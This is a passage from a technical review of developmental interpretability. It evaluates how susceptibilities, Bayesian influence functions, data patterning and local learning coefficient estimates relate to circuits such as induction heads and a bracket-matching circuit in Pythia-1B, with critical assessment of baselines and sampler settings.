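The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was nearly uniform across heads. It was positive for word endings and negative for spaces and the starts of words, so Baker and colleagues interpret it as the network's knowledge of word boundaries. But the shared average in the estimator would also produce a uniform component, so the first component's size is not good evidence that the heads act together.

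The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads correctly. It was positive for the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads, and negative for the other eleven. Choosing three first-layer and two second-layer heads at random would have a 1 in 1,568 chance of giving this set. The component also picked out the heads of the induction circuit in three more networks trained from other seeds, matching the earlier identifications in all four networks. Clustering by refined LLC had been less consistent for the first-layer heads, but it had to sort them into three groups, which is harder.

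The third component matched known heads less well. Five heads had positive values, and ablation had previously identified three of them as bracket-matching heads.

Agreement was worse for individual tokens. For two heads on two datasets, Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss when they ablated the head, and found a negligible correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. But one would expect some correlation if a negative susceptibility meant that the head helps to predict the token. They also found no relation between susceptibilities and a head's direct effect on the probabilities of different tokens. The evidence therefore supports using susceptibilities to group heads, but not yet to measure a head's effect on a particular token.

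Clusters of susceptibilities partly match the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon et al., 2026) looked for clusters of susceptibilities in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that 50% of those clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The overlap is substantial for two different models and methods, but its significance depends on how many clusters would match some feature by chance.

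### A map of tokens over training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues followed the three-million-parameter network through training. They treated each token's 16 susceptibilities, one per head, as its coordinates in a 16-dimensional space. They then flattened this space into a map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

Induction patterns were still mixed with other tokens at step 9,000, around the end of LM3, but had formed a separate region by step 17,500, at the end of LM4. By then, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens had risen from 2.3% to 6.4%. This fits the prefix-matching score, which also rose mainly during LM4. The maps of four networks looked very similar, even though different heads formed the induction circuit in each.

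The map also revealed a structure that nobody had looked for, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces. These had separated from the other tokens by step 9,000, and by the end of training they lay roughly in order of how many spaces came before them, which suggests that the network counts spaces. UMAP can create false separations, but the group at step 9,000 stayed separate when Wang and colleagues changed UMAP's main setting. They know of no circuit to compare the fin with, and suspect that the computation is spread over many heads. The tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent, because it often treats each space as a separate token.

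### Bayesian influence functions

A Bayesian influence function uses the same covariance but takes the loss on a second data point as φ. If ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on points i and j, the influence of i on j is

−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ).

A negative value means giving i more weight in training would lower the loss on j. Classical influence functions, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, estimate the same effect by inverting the Hessian. The Hessian can't be inverted when the loss has flat directions, so researchers have to add a damping term for neural networks. The covariance can be computed without inverting the Hessian, and in regular models the two kinds of influence agree as the amount of data grows.

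Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that influence should change during training. Suppose the posterior has a share p of its weight in one region and the rest in another. If the average losses on i and j differ between the regions by Δᵢ and Δⱼ, the difference adds

p(1 − p)·Δᵢ·Δⱼ

to the covariance. With differences of 2 and 1, this term is 0.5 when the regions have equal weight and about 0.1 when the split is 95 to 5. Influence should therefore peak at a phase transition, and it may change sign. However, the argument needs samples from both regions, and in practice a tether holds the sampler near one checkpoint. A measured peak may therefore have a different cause.

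Lee and colleagues tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The dog example lowered the loss on the sparrow while the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, but raised it when the network began to distinguish mammals from birds. To check the influence estimates independently, they retrained the network without the dog and recorded how the loss on the other objects changed at each step. The resulting curves had a similar shape to the estimates. Briefly removing an object had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak. This is good evidence that influence depends on timing, but the damped classical method showed a similar trend, so the experiment does not show that the Bayesian version is necessary.

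In Pythia language models, the influence of induction patterns on one another began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then weakened. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that the induction circuit in these models begins to form at about the same time and is strongest at around step 30,000. Lee and colleagues also gave induction patterns extra weight during part of training. Adding the weight as the circuit began to form accelerated the formation of induction heads significantly more than adding it earlier.

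### Changing the data to change a circuit

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse, to find the training data that would produce a desired structure. They call this patterning. Suppose that χ is a matrix with a row for each component and a column for each kind of data. A small change dh in the mix of data changes the components' average readings by dμ = χ·dh. The smallest change in the data that gives a desired dμ is

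dh = χ⁺·dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. If the desired change lies along one principal component, the solution is to give more or less weight to the tokens that go with that component.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter model. They scored training tokens on the second principal component, where induction patterns score strongly negative, and multiplied the loss on the most negative tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four networks with each weight for about 20,000 steps and measured the result with the prefix-matching and previous-token scores, which do not depend on susceptibilities.

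With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. The second component accounted for 0.98% of the variance in the analysed network, compared with 2.96% in one trained with ordinary weights. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. The networks with ordinary weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. However, the network with ordinary weights had the lowest loss on the original data.

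These are large effects in the predicted direction, but the only baseline was training with ordinary weights. A more informative baseline would change the weight of induction patterns found by a simple text search. Baker and colleagues had already used such a search to label tokens, and it takes almost no computation, whereas computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. Hiding repeated phrases from the training loss should prevent induction heads from forming, however one finds the phrases. The experiment confirms that the second component identifies data the circuit depends on, but a method requiring less computation might have worked equally well.

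Wang and Murfet also changed the data by hand, guided by the map of tokens. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space, the spacing fin no longer formed. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, a similar fin appeared for brackets. These experiments show that the map responds to patterns in the data, but they do not test the formula, because Wang and Murfet did not use it to choose the changes.

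### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment tests the theory more directly. It builds on work from 2025 in which Li and colleagues trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of up to 40 parentheses are correctly nested. The training data excluded every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not correctly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its accuracy on the excluded sequences is near 1 if it learned to check nesting and near 0 if it learned to compare counts.

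Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so according to the free energy formula the posterior should put more weight on the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities to 1,024 sequences in 30 of the trained networks, then compared the three networks closest to each rule.

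Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. In "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the sequence as opening ones. Wang and Murfet predicted that more almost nested sequences would raise the LLC of the nesting solution, and that more almost equal sequences would raise the LLC of the counting solution. They made a dataset for each type by replacing many of the original incorrect sequences with sequences of that type. They then estimated the LLC of 15 existing networks on each dataset and trained 100 new networks on each.

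| Training data | Rule it should favour | Change in LLC estimates | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Counting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Nesting | Lower for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, and the LLC estimates changed as predicted. With more almost-equal sequences, the networks moved towards nesting as intended, but not for the predicted reason. The LLC estimate for counting was predicted to rise, but both estimates fell, and the one for nesting fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes very small changes.

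Gradient descent might produce the same behaviour for reasons unrelated to the posterior. An almost-nested sequence breaks the nesting rule only at its end, so it provides a weak signal for learning that rule. In an almost-equal sequence, closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for long stretches, which clearly breaks the nesting rule, while the final counts are nearly equal. A network trained on many such sequences learns more easily to check the nesting. Someone who knew both rules might have chosen the same examples by this reasoning, and the experiment has no baseline with examples chosen this way. The sampler settings also give a τr² of only 0.2, so the LLC estimates may partly reflect how steep the loss is.

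Even so, this is stronger evidence than a match between an LLC curve and a circuit's formation, because Wang and Murfet used the measurements to make a prediction that could have failed, then tested it by changing the data accordingly and training new networks. Both rules classify the added sequences correctly, so they changed how the networks generalise without showing them any of the excluded cases.

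### Percolation and colliding particles

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* applies the method outside language and compares it with simpler measures. In the first experiment, a transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty cells. To make the training grids, the researchers filled each cell with a probability called the density, which varied across grids from 0.35 to 0.6. They kept only grids that percolated, meaning that a connected path of filled cells ran from bottom to top. Density is a natural parameter of the data, so the susceptibility can measure the response to a small change in density without a second dataset.

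The researchers isolated the part of the susceptibility that comes from critical cells, the cells that must be filled for the grid to percolate. This part was positive at every density and larger for sparser grids. They concluded that sparse grids are better for learning percolation, then tested this by retraining networks. They gave each network the bottom eight rows of a grid, let it fill in the rest, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks trained mostly on sparse grids learned to percolate faster, and those trained mostly on dense grids learned more slowly.

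Three other measures made the same conclusion harder to reach. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with density, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the densities. The third measure compared the gradient's direction at each density with its direction for critical cells. It ranked the densities consistently, but less clearly than the susceptibilities did, and it changed sign twice while the network was learning to percolate. This measure needs no sampling, whereas each susceptibility estimate used 12 chains of 10,240 steps. Counting critical cells might also have been enough, since sparse grids that percolate probably have fewer alternative paths and so more cells that must be filled.

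In the second experiment, a transformer with about 430,000 parameters learned to predict the motion of 64 particles in a box. This system has no natural parameter to vary, so the researchers gave more weight to states with larger total collision forces. The susceptibility of the attention heads was positive early in training and quickly became negative as the loss on colliding particles fell, while that of the whole network stayed nearly flat. Only the timing of the sign change links it to an independent measure of the network's skill, because the researchers did not retrain this network on different data. They also did not systematically test how much the results of either experiment depend on the sampler settings.

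## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

In the two-layer language model, Wang and colleagues started from LLC estimates and then looked for a circuit. Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit in Pythia-1B, a much larger language model with about a billion parameters, using only interventions. They then compared the circuit with the geometry of the loss at all 154 public checkpoints. Earlier LLC estimates for models of this size, such as those in the compressibility experiments of Urdshals and colleagues, could not be checked against an independently identified circuit.

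### The task and the circuit

The task is to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". A simple algorithm solves this with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to a list, removes the last entry whenever a bracket closes, and always closes the last bracket on the list. Because the algorithm is known, researchers can compute the exact value of every intermediate quantity, such as the nesting depth.

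Ji and colleagues mainly used strings with four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting, and scored the model only where the next token was a closing bracket. At the end of training, its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of these positions. In most of the errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which is usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the correct one ranked first at 86% of positions.

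Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. That makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, then searched for small sets that restored 80% of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Using attention patterns, path patching and probes, which are simple models that read a quantity from the network's activity, they assigned roles to 26 components in five stages:

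1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next layers update the stack.
3. Five later heads read which type of bracket to close.
4. An MLP in the twelfth layer maps that type to a closing bracket.
5. The MLPs in the last three layers shape the final prediction.

These stages are steps in the network's computation of each prediction, not periods of training like the developmental stages of the smaller transformers.

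To test the circuit, Ji and colleagues fitted a 24-dimensional space of activity that encodes the contents of the stack, then removed it from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random spaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. They also removed three directions that encode the answer from 15 components, which lowered accuracy to 39.3%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In a third test, keeping only the directions with a known meaning preserved 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket. This test is less informative because keeping directions chosen only for their high variance preserved 90%.

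The evidence for the stack and answer directions is therefore strong, but it is less certain which components belong to the circuit. Seven of the 11 heads in the answer test are not among the 26, so some components counted as outside the circuit write the answer. Some heads also changed roles during training. With two types of bracket, one head in the eighth layer helped at step 1,000 and slightly hindered at the end, while another head in that layer did the reverse. The removal tests used only the final checkpoint, so the list of 26 is a better guide to the trained network than to its earlier checkpoints.

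### One map from weights to predictions

Ji and colleagues argue that ablation effects and loss geometry should agree because both derive from the same map from a component's weights to the model's predictions on fixed inputs. Ablation measures how much the predictions change, and the LLC depends on which changes to the weights leave the predictions the same. Changing the weights can affect the rest of the network only through the component's output, so patching the changed output into the original network gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights.

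They measure both effects by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered network. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of K, which removes the bias that a slope in the loss causes in ordinary LLC estimates. However, K measures changes from the checkpoint's current predictions, including the wrong ones, not how well the network has learned the task.

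For a small change u to the component's weights,

K(u) ≈ ½ · uᵀFu, with F = JᵀΣJ.

J describes how the predictions respond to each weight, Σ describes how much each change in the predictions counts, and F is the component's Fisher information matrix. If J has constant rank in a neighbourhood of the checkpoint, the component's LLC is half that rank. The Fisher trace, the sum of F's eigenvalues, measures total steepness instead.

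In a simple example, the model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean s·w, where w is a component's only weight and s is how strongly later layers respond to it. Changing w by u gives a divergence of ½s²u², and ablating the component gives ½s²w². If s doubles, both quadruple, but the LLC remains 1/2. By this argument, ablation effects should rise and fall with the Fisher trace, but they need not follow the exact LLC, which counts constraints regardless of their strength.

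### SGLD outside the region of preserved predictions

The argument applies only to changes small enough to preserve the predictions. Ji and colleagues therefore defined a region in which the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, cross-entropy changes by at most 0.1 nats, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

Standard SGLD did not stay in this region. They ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each, with the tether at γ = 100 and nβ at 636. After 160 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵, the median chain had moved the weights by about three times their typical size. With a step size of 10⁻⁴, it had moved them by about seven times their typical size. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region at either step size. Nearly all the LLC estimates were negative, because the sampler's gradient steps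 had fine-tuned the model on the test strings.

The displacement comes almost entirely from the injected noise. Over 160 steps at the smaller step size, noise alone spreads each weight by √(160 × 10⁻⁵), or 0.04, which is about three times the size of a typical weight in this model. Longer chains would go further, since a tether of γ = 100 allows a spread of 0.1 in flat directions. Holding the spread to 5% of a typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000, at which the samples hardly depend on the loss. Cai describes a similar dilemma in small networks, where a tether tight enough to keep the chain from moving into regions of lower loss also dominates the estimate. For Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues concluded that they had to restrict the samples to the region directly.

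The usual checks on a sampler may not reveal this problem. Hoogland and colleagues recommend the weakest tether that keeps a chain from escaping to a better optimum. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* rejected settings if the loss traces had large spikes, did not level off, or levelled off at different values. A chain can pass all these checks at a loss so high that the model's predictions are no longer intact.

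In another experiment, Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on the whole network at every checkpoint with almost no tether, and the resulting LLC curve was misleading. The sampled loss was always very high and varied little between checkpoints, so subtracting each checkpoint's own loss gave roughly the training curve turned upside down. Over all checkpoints, the LLC estimate had a correlation of about 0.99 with minus the loss, though the relationship was much looser after step 2,000. Such an estimate steps up whenever the loss steps down, even if degeneracy does not change. The toy autoencoder shows the same pattern of "opposing staircases", although experiments on small networks used much stronger tethers. This artefact also cannot explain LM3, where the estimate falls while the loss is falling.

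The displacements may be smaller in small models too. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD with γ = 300 on their three-million-parameter model. That value of γ limits the spread in flat directions to about 0.06 per weight, and weights tend to be larger in narrower networks. Measuring how far the predictions move in those runs would show whether the displacements are smaller.

### Ranking the components at the final checkpoint

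For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with a Metropolis sampler, which rejects some steps so that it samples the intended distribution. The tether let each weight vary by about a tenth of its typical size. On bracket strings, components with higher LLC estimates generally had larger ablation effects, with many exceptions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 across all 144 components, 0.80 among the 16 MLPs and 0.51 among the 128 heads.

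These estimates measure almost only steepness, and their rank correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997. With these settings τr² is 10, and each direction's contribution is still nearly proportional to its curvature. This τr² is in units of typical weight size, so it isn't comparable with the values for earlier experiments. The 0.64 is therefore evidence that steepness tracks causal importance, and anyone could have obtained it from the Fisher trace without sampling.

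On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18. Ji and colleagues point out that they did not identify the circuit on natural text, but that cannot fully explain the drop. The comparison does not use the circuit, covers all 144 components, and measures both quantities on the same text. The stack directions also matter on natural text, where removing them lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, so some of the drop in correlation may be noise.

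The strength of the intervention doesn't explain the disagreement either. When Ji and colleagues reduced each component's output by only 1%, the correlation on natural text was still just 0.19. Their explanation is that ablation changes a component's output in one particular direction, whereas the LLC estimate adds up the responses to changes in all its weights.

The result also depends on the units used to measure the weights. When Ji and colleagues repeated the estimates with the same absolute spread for every weight, instead of a spread proportional to typical weight size, the correlation rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. The spread was also smaller overall, so the change of units may not be the only reason for the rise. The exact LLC does not depend on such choices, but its estimate at a finite temperature does, and the theory does not determine which units are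 right. The correlation of 0.16 is therefore only weak evidence against a correspondence, and 0.64 is only weak evidence of how strong a correspondence is.

### Changes during training

A method for monitoring training must detect when a component's role changes. For each component, Ji and colleagues compared the change in geometry between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in its ablation effect, after removing whatever the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step could explain. The table gives the median rank correlations over the 144 components, and the correlations after replacing each component's own ablation effect with another series.

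| Measure of geometry | Own ablation effect | Median effect over all components | Effect of another, random component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Response to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Fisher trace's correlation of 0.51 with a component's own ablation effect is reliable. It was positive for 97% of components, and Ji and colleagues reproduced it on new strings. But the correlation is almost as high, at 0.50, when the component's own effect is replaced with the median effect over all components, and even a random component's effect gives 0.26. The Fisher trace mainly follows a trend across the whole model, in which most components become more or less important at about the same time, so it is more useful for detecting when something changes than for locating the change.

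One reason is that a component's trace depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints to find which weights caused each change in the trace. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, the layers that feed it for 35%, and the rest of the network, mainly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, changes in the components' inputs raised the trace, while changes in their own weights would have lowered it. The same caution applies to the refined LLC of an attention head, which can change while the head's weights stay the same.

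Ji and colleagues calculated the count of constrained directions from the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, as the LLC estimate at a very large τr² of one million. Each direction with a curvature well above one millionth contributes about 1/2, however steep it is. The count is closer to the theoretical LLC than the trace is, and more specific to its component. After they also removed what the trace could explain, changes in the count correlated with changes in ablation effect at 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 components in it.

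Ji and colleagues attribute the low value to how circuit components grow. Suppose a direction's curvature rises from 0.001 to 0.004. Its contribution to the trace quadruples, but its contribution to the count stays at about 0.50, because the direction was already constrained. If a circuit becomes more influential by strengthening existing directions, a count will miss the change. This fits the example with the weight w, in which the LLC stayed at 1/2 for every s. The result weakens the case for using the LLC to detect circuits as they develop, because the count did worst on the components with known roles. However, there are answer-writing heads outside the 26, so a different boundary could make the contrast less sharp.

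The last row of the table measures how much the predictions change when a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down. This measure correlates almost perfectly with the ablation effect, but scaling the output is close to a small ablation. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation effects.

### Redundant heads and joint ablation

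Ablating one component at a time can underestimate its importance if others do the same job. At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads in the first layer together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, out of 3.55. Ablating them one at a time produced effects that added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33, so most of the redundancy had gone, although the intact model's preference was almost the same.

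A singular model can contain redundancy that neither ablating a single component nor estimating its LLC reveals. Ji and colleagues give the example of the function a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is u²v². Changing one weight alone leaves the error at zero, so each weight has an LLC of zero, but the two together have an LLC of 1/2. The Hessian is also zero at this point, so in principle estimating the LLC of a group of components could reveal redundancy that curvature cannot.

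In Pythia-1B, the estimates for the eight heads did not show this pattern. The joint estimate at the final checkpoint was 3.90, which is 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. A purely quadratic loss also gives a joint estimate below the sum when changes to different heads can partly cancel, as in (u + v)². The joint estimate rose from 1.07 at step 8,000 to 1.80 at step 32,000 and 3.90 at the end, while the joint ablation effect rose from 1.38 to 2.80 and then fell to 1.56. These results give no sign that the joint estimate tracks the group's importance, though they cover only three checkpoints.

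Ji and colleagues also report that changes in the summed Fisher traces of the eight heads tracked changes in the summed effects of ablating each head separately (correlation 0.71), but not changes in the effect of ablating them together (0.03). This contrast is less clear because they measured ablation effects by divergence for the first correlation and by preference for the correct bracket for the second. When they used preference for both, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.03, with overlapping confidence intervals.

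They had more success with pairs of components. They measured how changing one component alters the network's response to another, using a quantity that the Fisher matrix does not contain. Over training, this quantity correlated with the part of the effect of ablating both components together that ablating each one separately does not explain. The median correlation was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs. The effect is small, but it held on three new sets of strings. Because this quantity is not the LLC, the result supports the wider claim that geometry beyond curvature matters, but it does not support the usual LLC estimator.

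### Does the LLC add anything beyond curvature?

Wang and colleagues argued that the LLC improves on Hessian-based measures because it captures how the loss behaves beyond second order. Earlier comparisons could not test this properly because they used only summaries of the curvature, such as the trace. Ji and colleagues instead put the whole Fisher spectrum into the finite-temperature formula.

Within the region where predictions were preserved, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. The leading correction beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate at a τr² of 10,000. It grew when the weights moved further, reaching 30% to 60% for some MLPs, but those samples were outside the region. The correction also didn't help identify important components. Its changes had a correlation of −0.07 with changes in ablation effect, and it followed nearly the same path over training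 for every component.

This makes Fisher information a serious alternative to the LLC estimate. It requires only a single checkpoint, gives the quadratic part of the estimate at every temperature, and needs no tether or step size. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) proposes a similar shortcut that uses the spectra of a layer's activity and Fisher matrix to look for unused directions. Singular learning theory still explains why the number of constrained directions should matter, but in this experiment Fisher information, an ordinary statistical tool, could be used to count them.

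A defender of LLC estimates can reply that their dependence on a chosen temperature is a strength. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, show that LLC estimates ignore patterns in the data that are too weak to pass a threshold. They call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial" and argue that an estimate characterises a simplified version of the data distribution. On this view, an estimate can be informative even where the exact LLC cannot be determined. The Pythia-1B results fit this description well, because the count of constrained directions never levelled off. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in τr² up to one million, and faster beyond that, so there was no single count to find.

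But the correlation depends on the temperature. For components outside the circuit, it fell from 0.47 at a τr² of one million to 0.12 at 1,000. A researcher who chose the temperature after seeing the ablation effects could make the correspondence look strong or weak. Anyone using the method for monitoring would have to fix the temperature in advance or show that a result holds over a wide range.

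The temperature also limits what Ji and colleagues' result can rule out. A direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power contributes 1/4 to the exact LLC, but it may contribute almost nothing to an estimate until τ is extremely large. The experiment therefore shows that, at the temperatures they could check, estimates of Pythia-1B's LLC depend only on curvature, which is what matters for using the LLC as an instrument. It leaves open whether the exact LLC also depends only on curvature.

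Defenders can also reply that Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD, which Hitchcock and Hoogland had already found unreliable. Recent work on large models uses the version with RMSProp scaling. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet used this version on a nine-billion-parameter reward model, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports better results from it over a wider range of settings. A better sampler would avoid the divergence that Ji and colleagues saw at the larger step size. But it might still leave the region where predictions are preserved, because the scaling is meant to change how fast the sampler explores without changing the distribution it explores. If the tether is too weak to keep that distribution within the region, a better sampler will leave the region more reliably.

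Defenders could also question whether the region is the right one, because the SGLD estimates from far outside it tracked one aspect of learning. As Pythia-1B trained, a probe became better at reading the distance to the last unclosed bracket from an early layer. The components' SGLD estimates followed this improvement with a median correlation of 0.46, after adjustment for loss, weight size and training step, while none of the local measures followed it. But the correlation between changes in the estimates and changes in the probe's performance from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02. The estimates shared a slow trend with the probe but did not show when it improved, which a method for finding stages needs to do.

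The strongest reply is that Ji and colleagues studied one model on one synthetic problem, which the model had only partly learned, and that their comparisons mainly concern single components. Hoogland and colleagues had used the LLC estimate of a whole network on its training data to find plateaus. Ji and colleagues did not look for plateaus in Pythia-1B or compare them with the development of the bracket circuit, so their results do not directly test that use. The public checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, which is longer than the first stage of the two-layer language model. A direct test would need denser checkpoints, samples that preserve the model's predictions, and a comparison of the resulting plateaus with those in a curve calculated from the Fisher spectrum alone.

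## How well the detected stages match mechanisms

The cases so far used different standards for saying that a stage of training matches a mechanism. In Pythia-1B, researchers identified the circuit before measuring the geometry of the loss. In the two-layer language model, they first divided training into stages and then looked for what had changed. Comparing the cases requires a common list of criteria.

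### What a match requires

The LLC estimate should change when the mechanism forms. Testing this requires choosing whether to date the behavioural or the internal transition, because the two need not happen together, as Barez and colleagues point out. In modular addition, for instance, the circuit that generalises grows gradually while accuracy on held-out pairs is still flat. The estimate should also stay steady when no mechanism is forming, because if it changes constantly, its changes will coincide with any event.

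Evidence for the mechanism should come from something other than the estimate, preferably from interventions. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), which tracks how predictably weights move during training, warns that the alignment of its measures with other events "should not be interpreted as mechanistic evidence". A successful probe also does not show that the network has learned to use the information the probe recovers. Ji and colleagues could recover the nesting depth of a bracket string from Pythia-1B before any training, with an R² of 0.864.

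The match should recur in networks trained from other seeds, and it should reveal something that simpler statistics, such as the loss or the trace of the Hessian, do not. The hardest requirement is to predict changes in the estimate in advance, and their timing is harder to predict than their direction.

The table applies these requirements to the main cases. It includes susceptibilities, which come from the same kind of sampling as LLC estimates. In the last column, "direction" means the theory predicted a rise or a fall but not its timing.

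| Case | Agreement in timing | Still when nothing forms | Independent evidence | Repetition | Advantage over simpler statistics | Predicted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy autoencoder | Good | No | Known solutions | Transitions in at most 8 of 30 runs | None over the loss | Direction |
| Two-layer language model | Good at step 900 and in LM4 | Untested | Attention and ablation scores | Curve in 5 runs, scores in 1 | Two boundaries the Hessian trace misses | No |
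| Regression transformer | Good in LR1, looser later | Possibly, in LR5 | Exact best predictor | Curve in 5 runs | Later boundaries, unclear in the loss | No |
| Single attention heads | Good for induction heads | Untested | Ablation, path patching | 4 networks, best for induction heads | Little over ablation | One head's speciality |
| Modular addition | Good on average | No | Held-out accuracy | 100 runs | Only after generalisation | Direction |
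| Maze agent | Good | On the first plateau, not the last | Known policies | 25 runs | Little over regret | Direction |
| Susceptibilities | Good for induction | Yes, for induction | Attention scores | 4 networks | Untested against a text search | Effects of new training data |
| Pythia-1B components | Moderate, mostly a shared trend | No | Circuit found by interventions | 1 model, new inputs | None over Fisher information | No |

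### Why some cases agree better

Detected stages match changes in mechanism most closely in time when a network moves between a few distinct solutions, such as two polygons or two policies. This kind of move changes much of the network at once, so it can show up in a single number measured for the whole network. A language model learns many things at the same time, and only the largest changes are likely to produce a plateau.

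In Pythia-1B, measurements of individual components mostly follow a similar course over training. For a typical pair of components, the rank correlation over training was 0.91 between their Fisher traces and 0.47 between their ablation effects. The traces are therefore much more alike than the roles they would need to distinguish. Changes in a component's trace correlated with changes in its ablation effect at 0.56 for components in the circuit and 0.49 for the rest, so belonging to the circuit made little difference.

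The LLC adds least in the cases where the timing of its changes matches best. When solutions are few and distinct, the loss, regret or held-out accuracy usually shows the transition too. The LLC would be most useful where those curves are smooth, but the evidence for a match is weaker there. In modular addition and the maze, the independent evidence is also behavioural. It consists of accuracy and policies, which show what a network does but not how. The published curves for modular addition are averages over 100 runs, which can line up even if the peaks in individual runs are scattered.

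Few studies have tested whether the measurements stay unchanged when no mechanism forms. The clearest positive result concerns susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet trained a network with no weight on induction patterns. Hardly any induction heads formed, and the principal component associated with them also shrank. They analysed only one network of each kind.

### Results from inside and outside the group

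Daniel Murfet co-authored the paper that introduced the LLC estimator, as well as every study in the table except those on modular addition and Pythia-1B. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one group of collaborators, many of them at Timaeus.

Results elsewhere are more mixed. The modular addition study is largely favourable. The forum rerun of the toy autoencoder rejected the claim that drift in the LLC tracks circuit formation, and Ji and colleagues found a moderate correspondence that was mostly a shared trend. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested how the LLC grows with problem difficulty in several families of small networks. It also tested whether free energy predicts the rate of transitions the way an energy barrier sets the rate of a chemical reaction. Some experiments recovered known scaling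 laws, but others deviated from the theory.

This difference is weak evidence of bias, because the outside groups mostly asked different questions, and Ji and colleagues used a far larger model. The outside results are also not fully independent, since Cullen and colleagues used DevInterp, a software package from Timaeus, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. An outside replication of the language model study, with new seeds and a separately written sampler, would be more informative than another new case.

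### Four kinds of mismatch

Some detected stages have no known mechanism. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a later version of their study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found no significant change in the last stage of either transformer. These stages take up 66% of the language model's training steps and 36% of the regression transformer's. The fall in the one-layer model's LLC estimate between steps 400 and 900 is also unexplained.

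When no mechanism is found for a stage, the mechanistic measure may have missed it. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a component always produces the same output at a given position in synthetic strings. Replacing that output with its average for the position changes nothing, so the ablation effect is zero. But changing the component's weights would alter the predictions, and its LLC is 1/2. On richer text, where the component's output also depends on the context, the same ablation would have an effect. Ablation may therefore miss a stage's mechanism on one set of inputs and detect it on another.

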